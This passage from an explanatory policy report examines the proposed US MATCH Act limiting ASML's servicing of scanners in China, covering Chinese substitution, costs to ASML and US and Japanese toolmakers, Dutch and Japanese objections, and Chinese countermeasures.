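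The lithography engineer @lithos_graphein takes this argument furthest. The engineer argues that once ASML left, the state-owned toolmaker Shanghai Aishengna could service the fleet and read the machine data that ASML now keeps to itself. Aishengna could learn from that data how ASML improves its scanners from one version to the next, which is harder to learn from the hardware. On this view, the US government would give up its hold over the machines in exchange for a temporary fall in output.

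Supporters of the bill reply that China has wanted to replace foreign tools all along. CSIS points out that a Chinese government plan from 2015, years before the US controls, called for a domestic immersion scanner before 2025. According to IO+, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House China committee, told the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that Beijing would "inevitably" use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push the company out.

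Chiu (2026), in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, says continued foreign servicing speeds up progress on China's immersion scanners. Patel and colleagues describe one way this could happen, in which Chinese fabs set up a domestic tool beside a foreign one, run the same experiments on both and use the foreign tool's readings to tune the domestic one. This requires only a working foreign machine, so it is a good argument against selling more machines, but it supports a servicing ban only if the ban makes the existing ones unreliable.

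The market figures partly support both sides. CSIS found that Chinese toolmakers supplied only 9.6 per cent of the equipment bought in China in 2023, while the research firm Bernstein estimated 15 per cent. Chinese toolmakers grew quickly both before and after the US controls, and their research spending rose more slowly after 2021 than before, so the controls do not appear to have started the industry's growth.

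But the industry association puts the domestic share of Chinese fabs' purchases at 35 per cent in 2025, up from about 10 per cent three years earlier. The CSIS figure is not directly comparable because it covers all customers operating in China, including foreign chipmakers. The association's figures still rose steeply after October 2022. Chinese toolmakers also gained most in etching and deposition, where American suppliers had withdrawn from advanced fabs, and least in lithography, where ASML had stayed.

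This pattern fits Dassen's warning, but scanners are also much harder to build than etching tools, and CSIS considers technical difficulty a better predictor of Chinese progress than export controls. Since the end of 2025, the government has also pushed substitution by requiring Chinese fabs that add capacity to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers. A cut-off would probably speed up substitution in lithography by removing the fabs' preferred supplier, but Chinese firms would still have to build a working scanner.

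### China's own immersion scanner

Aishengna has begun to produce a Chinese immersion deep ultraviolet scanner. *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a July Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the company absorbed engineers from two older Chinese scanner projects and planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT were to receive the first machines. Reuters' source said the scanner needed more testing and remained far behind ASML's.

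Tom's Hardware reports that the first units are for trials on production lines and that nobody has published the scanner's speed or overlay. An earlier prototype from one of the absorbed teams was compared to a model ASML introduced in 2008. In the worked example, the drop in uptime reduces output as much as removing 60 scanners would. The 20 new scanners planned for 2027 would replace a third of that lost output if they matched the NXT:1980i, or a sixth if they ran at half its speed.

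In June 2026, a month before the production news, AI Futures Project forecast that a Chinese scanner able to make 7-nanometre chips would reach large-scale commercial use in the mid-2030s. It measured how long ASML and the wider industry had taken to make the same progress and added those periods to Chinese starting dates, which gave a range from 2032 to 2038. The method relies on the history of a single successful company, and Chinese engineers can copy choices that ASML had to discover. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis has predicted a fully Chinese machine by 2030. The five scanners planned for 2026 do not show which forecast is right, because AI Futures Project had already taken a working prototype into account and was forecasting large-scale use.

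Chinese fabs have slowed the development of domestic scanners by preferring ASML machines, which yield more good chips. A new scanner improves only when a busy fab runs real wafers through it and reports what goes wrong. The best reason to believe Dassen is that a fab that could no longer maintain its ASML scanners would put up with a worse domestic one and help its maker fix it. But Aishengna would gain those customers years before it could supply them in large numbers, and it would still need Japanese components, which future controls could block.

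### How delay and licences would weaken the effect

Chinese companies used the two years that AEI counts between the first American controls and the Dutch licensing of the older immersion scanners to buy machines. The 150-day deadline reported for the MATCH Act would also give fabs enough time to order more parts and bring forward a major service. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026 and ASML overhauled a scanner just before the deadline at the end of May, the next six-monthly service would be due around the end of November 2027. A 240-day deadline would push that into early 2028.

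Licensing could weaken the effect much more. After the United States put SMIC on its Entity List in 2020, officials approved 110 of one toolmaker's 196 applications to supply it, according to chip-industry site SemiWiki's summary of the House committee's findings. If officials treated servicing the same way, many scanners would stay close to 90 per cent uptime.

It would be hard to allow repairs without also allowing upgrades because, as Tom's Hardware notes, a like-for-like replacement is difficult to tell from a part that improves the machine. ASML is already barred from major upgrades, so licensing ordinary repairs would leave Chinese output of advanced chips almost unchanged.

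## What would the restrictions cost, and how have allies and China responded?

Most of the cost would fall on toolmakers that still work in advanced Chinese fabs, above all ASML. The company took in €27 billion from sales and maintenance in China over three years, between 26 and 36 per cent of its revenue, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). China's share of revenue is now falling faster than the amount ASML earns there. In 2025 China accounted for 33 per cent of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue, about €10.8 billion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). ASML expects that share to fall to about 20 per cent in 2026, but in July it forecast total sales of €43 billion to €45 billion (ASML, 2026), so China would still bring in nearly €9 billion.

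### Lost sales and lost servicing

Bank of America estimated that a full ban on immersion sales and servicing in China would cut ASML's revenue by 14 to 15 per cent and its operating profit by 16 to 17 per cent, according to AllMind AI's *What is MATCH Act and what it means for ASML?*, an automated news summary. The bank put China's share of ASML's sales at about 29 per cent, while ASML forecasts 20 per cent. If the loss shrank in proportion, a ban would cost ASML about 10 per cent of revenue, or €4.4 billion a year.

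Most of that would be lost tool sales. IO+ attributes the bank's percentages to ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, and applies them to a ban on servicing alone, but servicing in China brings in far less than that. An earlier IO+ article says servicing revenue there is usually estimated at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, compared with total Chinese sales of up to $9 billion. Bank of America itself once put the cost of servicing restrictions alone at 1 to 3 per cent of group sales. ASML reports only worldwide revenue for servicing and upgrades, which it calls "installed base management". That revenue was €5.25 billion in the first half of 2026, or 29 per cent of sales.

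ASML could replace some of the lost tool sales by selling machines elsewhere, which the bank's estimate excludes. Demand elsewhere is strong, and if ASML's forecasts hold, its sales outside China will grow from about €22 billion in 2025 to about €35 billion in 2026. However, customers who can buy EUV machines need fewer of the older scanners that Chinese fabs want.

Service income is harder to replace, since it depends on machines already in China. But ASML would not lose all of it, because it could keep servicing scanners at unlisted Chinese plants and might get licences for some work at listed ones.

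### American and Japanese toolmakers

In their 2025 financial years, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA each made 30 to 35 per cent of their sales in China, to fabs that US rules still let them supply. Services brought in a little over a fifth of worldwide revenue at Applied Materials and KLA. Lam's figure was more than a third, but it also includes spare parts, upgrades and refurbished tools.

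The MATCH Act would reduce the competition these companies face, though it would not let them back into advanced Chinese fabs. A fab that cannot buy an etching tool from Lam can now buy one from Tokyo Electron and pay the company to maintain it, which gives Tokyo Electron revenue for research and experience with difficult processes. Equal treatment would also remove one reason for Chinese fabs that make older chips to prefer Japanese suppliers, whose engineers are now less likely to be ordered home.

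The gain could be small, however. Chinese rather than American toolmakers would probably win many of the orders Japanese firms lost. American companies could also lose some sales they are still allowed to make, because the bill's ban on listed tools covers all of China.

Tokyo Electron made about 40 per cent of its sales in China in the year to March 2025. Wang (2026), in *China's chip-equipment push starts to weigh on Japanese suppliers*, reports that five major Japanese suppliers' combined sales in China fell by 12 per cent in the year to March 2026, as China built up its own equipment industry. Some of the revenue that a ban would put at risk may therefore disappear even without a ban.

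### Two years of American requests

The US government first tried to persuade its allies. In March 2024 Alan Estevez, then head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said the United States was asking them to stop their companies from servicing some chipmaking tools in China.

Neither the Netherlands nor Japan imposed a general ban. Later that year, members of the Dutch lower house, the Tweede Kamer, asked what else the government might do besides letting export licences for machine parts lapse. The government replied that it continuously monitored national security risks and could change its policy if the technology warranted it, but it did not commit to further restrictions.

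In February 2026, members of the House of Representatives urged the Trump administration in a letter to put more pressure on the allies. The MATCH Act followed in April, with a deadline for them. The administration has also pressed ASML directly. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick accused the company of getting around export restrictions and said that one of its most sophisticated machines had reached China, which ASML denied. TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026) cites a Dutch report from August that US officials were preparing to demand a near-total ban on ASML's equipment sales to China.

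Supporters of the bill say that voluntary alignment has had years to work and has failed. Their case is strong on servicing, because Dutch and Japanese engineers may still work at SMIC more than two and a half years after Estevez's request. It is weaker on sales, where persuasion has worked, though slowly. The Dutch government criticised American restrictions in 2023 but has since introduced and tightened its own (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*).

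### What the Dutch government objects to

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the bill went "way too far" and could put Europe at an unacceptable disadvantage. His main complaint is about who decides. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, quotes the Dutch foreign ministry calling measures that reach across borders "unacceptable between partners". The Chinese state-media article *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" in early December.

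*Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Handel* (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026), an exchange of written questions and answers, gives the fullest account of the Dutch position. Sjoerdsma said that his government shared its allies' concerns about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology. But Dutch controls rest on the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, which treats all destinations alike and requires officials to judge each application on its merits. A presumption of denial for all of China would be hard to reconcile with either principle. Even so, the Dutch government has used this system to block all EUV sales to China.

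The same answers describe the servicing rule as a licence requirement with a presumption of denial. That is the harsher of the two possible readings of the amended House text, and it may explain some of the alarm in The Hague. Hoogeveen asked whether a ban would force ASML to break its service contracts. Sjoerdsma did not answer directly, but said the effect would depend on the detailed regulations and any exceptions.

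Sjoerdsma also accuses the United States of a double standard, because it lets American companies sell some advanced AI chips to China while asking its allies to give up more business there. "That doesn't add up," he said, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. IO+ cites Nvidia, which the US government allowed to keep selling advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. The criticism is fair when applied to the administration but weaker when applied to Congress, which may pass the MATCH Act together with the two bills on AI chips. If all three became law, the Dutch would lose much of this argument.

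### The Dutch plan, and Japan's quieter approach

The Dutch government's first aim is to stop the bill, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen told reporters in Beijing on 25 November, according to the Chinese news report *荷兰外相在华表态* (凤凰网, 2026). Sjoerdsma is working on this with the European Commission, Germany and France. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has publicly taken the Dutch side, saying on 30 November that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed."

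If the bill passes, the Dutch will ask the US administration not to enforce it. That may be partly possible. US officials would have to issue the regulations that Congress ordered, but if the final text gave them discretion over servicing licences, they could approve most of ASML's applications.

The last part of the plan is to limit the damage through the EU, possibly with countermeasures. In *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma (Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking)*, Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament that European law offers several ways to soften the effect of foreign laws, but declined to say which the government might use. One is the EU's blocking statute, which forbids European companies to obey the foreign laws it lists. It would be an awkward protection for ASML, because if the statute listed the American law, ASML would break European law by complying with it.

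Japan's government has not campaigned against the bill as publicly as the Dutch have, though Tokyo Electron and Nikon also have an interest in keeping their Chinese customers. Japan depends on the United States for its defence and is already in a trade dispute with China, so it has good reasons to avoid an open quarrel with Washington.

### What leverage do American components give Washington?

ASML cannot ignore an American rule, because the US government can refuse to license exports of Cymer's light sources from California. ASML also has American employees and customers, and would risk heavy penalties if it broke US law.

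The most drastic use of this power would be to cut ASML off from American parts altogether. But ASML would then struggle to supply EUV machines to TSMC, Samsung and Intel, and American AI companies would soon run short of chips. US officials could more believably threaten to refuse licences only for parts going to Chinese fabs. ASML could then no longer replace a worn-out Cymer laser there with a new one, though a Dutch engineer could still recalibrate a scanner.

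Europe has leverage too, because only ASML makes EUV machines. IO+ reports that some critics of the Dutch government think ASML is Europe's strongest source of geopolitical leverage and that the government has been too timid about using it. But holding back EUV machines would do the same damage as an American cut-off, and ASML would lose its best customers.

### Chinese threats

China's best-known threat over servicing was aimed at Japan. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that senior Chinese officials had repeatedly warned their Japanese counterparts of severe economic retaliation if Japan further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Toyota had privately told Japanese officials that it feared China would cut off minerals needed to make cars. The dispute could therefore have cost Toyota more than it cost the toolmaker Tokyo Electron.

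Beijing has been vaguer about the MATCH Act. In April 2026, China's commerce ministry said the bill would disrupt global chip supply chains and that China would take "necessary measures" to protect its companies. Beijing repeated the warning about supply chains in July, after senators moved to add the bill to the defence package (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

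Meanwhile, China has courted the Dutch. Its commerce minister, Wang Wentao, met Sjoerdsma in July and called for secure chip supply chains (Li, 2026, *Beijing seeks chip stability and fair market access during Dutch trade mission*). During Berendsen's visit in November, the two foreign ministers issued a declaration reaffirming their countries' dialogue on export controls.

### Chinese laws against complying with foreign sanctions

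On 7 April 2026, five days after the MATCH Act was introduced, China's State Council also issued regulations that allow countermeasures against foreign laws it considers unlawfully extraterritorial. Sjoerdsma told parliament that China would draw up a list of foreign organisations and people who help carry out such laws, and that its countermeasures could also apply outside China.

These powers threaten toolmakers directly. According to IO+, decrees adopted this year carry heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. If ASML had agreed to maintain a scanner at SMIC and the US government refused it a licence, ASML would break American law by sending engineers and might break Chinese law by withholding them. In the latter case, the Chinese authorities could target its staff and property in China.

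Beijing would have to use these powers carefully, because if it punished ASML severely enough to drive the company out, Chinese fabs would lose the servicing that US law still permitted. Penalties would do China less harm once ASML had already stopped most of its work there.

### Measures China has already taken

China's export controls on rare earths have come closest to hurting toolmakers. In October 2025 ASML was preparing for disruption because it needs these metals for production, according to The Edge Singapore. At the end of that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, under which China suspended its newest controls until 10 November 2026.

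That date has passed, so the controls now apply unless the two governments extended the suspension. The governments may still have an understanding. After the US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips on 16 November, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson complained that it ran counter to the "common understandings between the two countries". Passing the MATCH Act would give Beijing a reason to restore any controls that remain suspended. Those controls would hurt not only ASML but also carmakers and electronics firms, which use the same metals in magnets and motors.

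Other Chinese measures have mostly hurt companies outside the toolmaking industry:

- **Nexperia.** In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of this Chinese-owned chipmaker, and China blocked exports from its Chinese factory. Carmakers ran short of simple chips, while ASML kept trading.
- **Japanese companies and institutions.** In June 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to 20 Japanese entities and put another 20 on a watch list. 闫 (2026), in *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities*, gives the official reason as Japan's "re-militarization".
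- **Dichlorosilane.** In September 2026 China began to demand deposits of up to 99.2 per cent on imports of this chipmaking gas from Japan. ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026) reports that the Japanese government protested. The deposits hurt Japanese chemical makers and raise costs for the Chinese fabs that buy from them.

Although China did not present any of these actions as a response to limits on servicing, they show that it is willing to pressure a government by hurting industries unrelated to the original dispute. The Dutch and Japanese governments therefore have to consider their carmakers and chemical companies, as well as ASML and Tokyo Electron, when deciding whether to match American controls.
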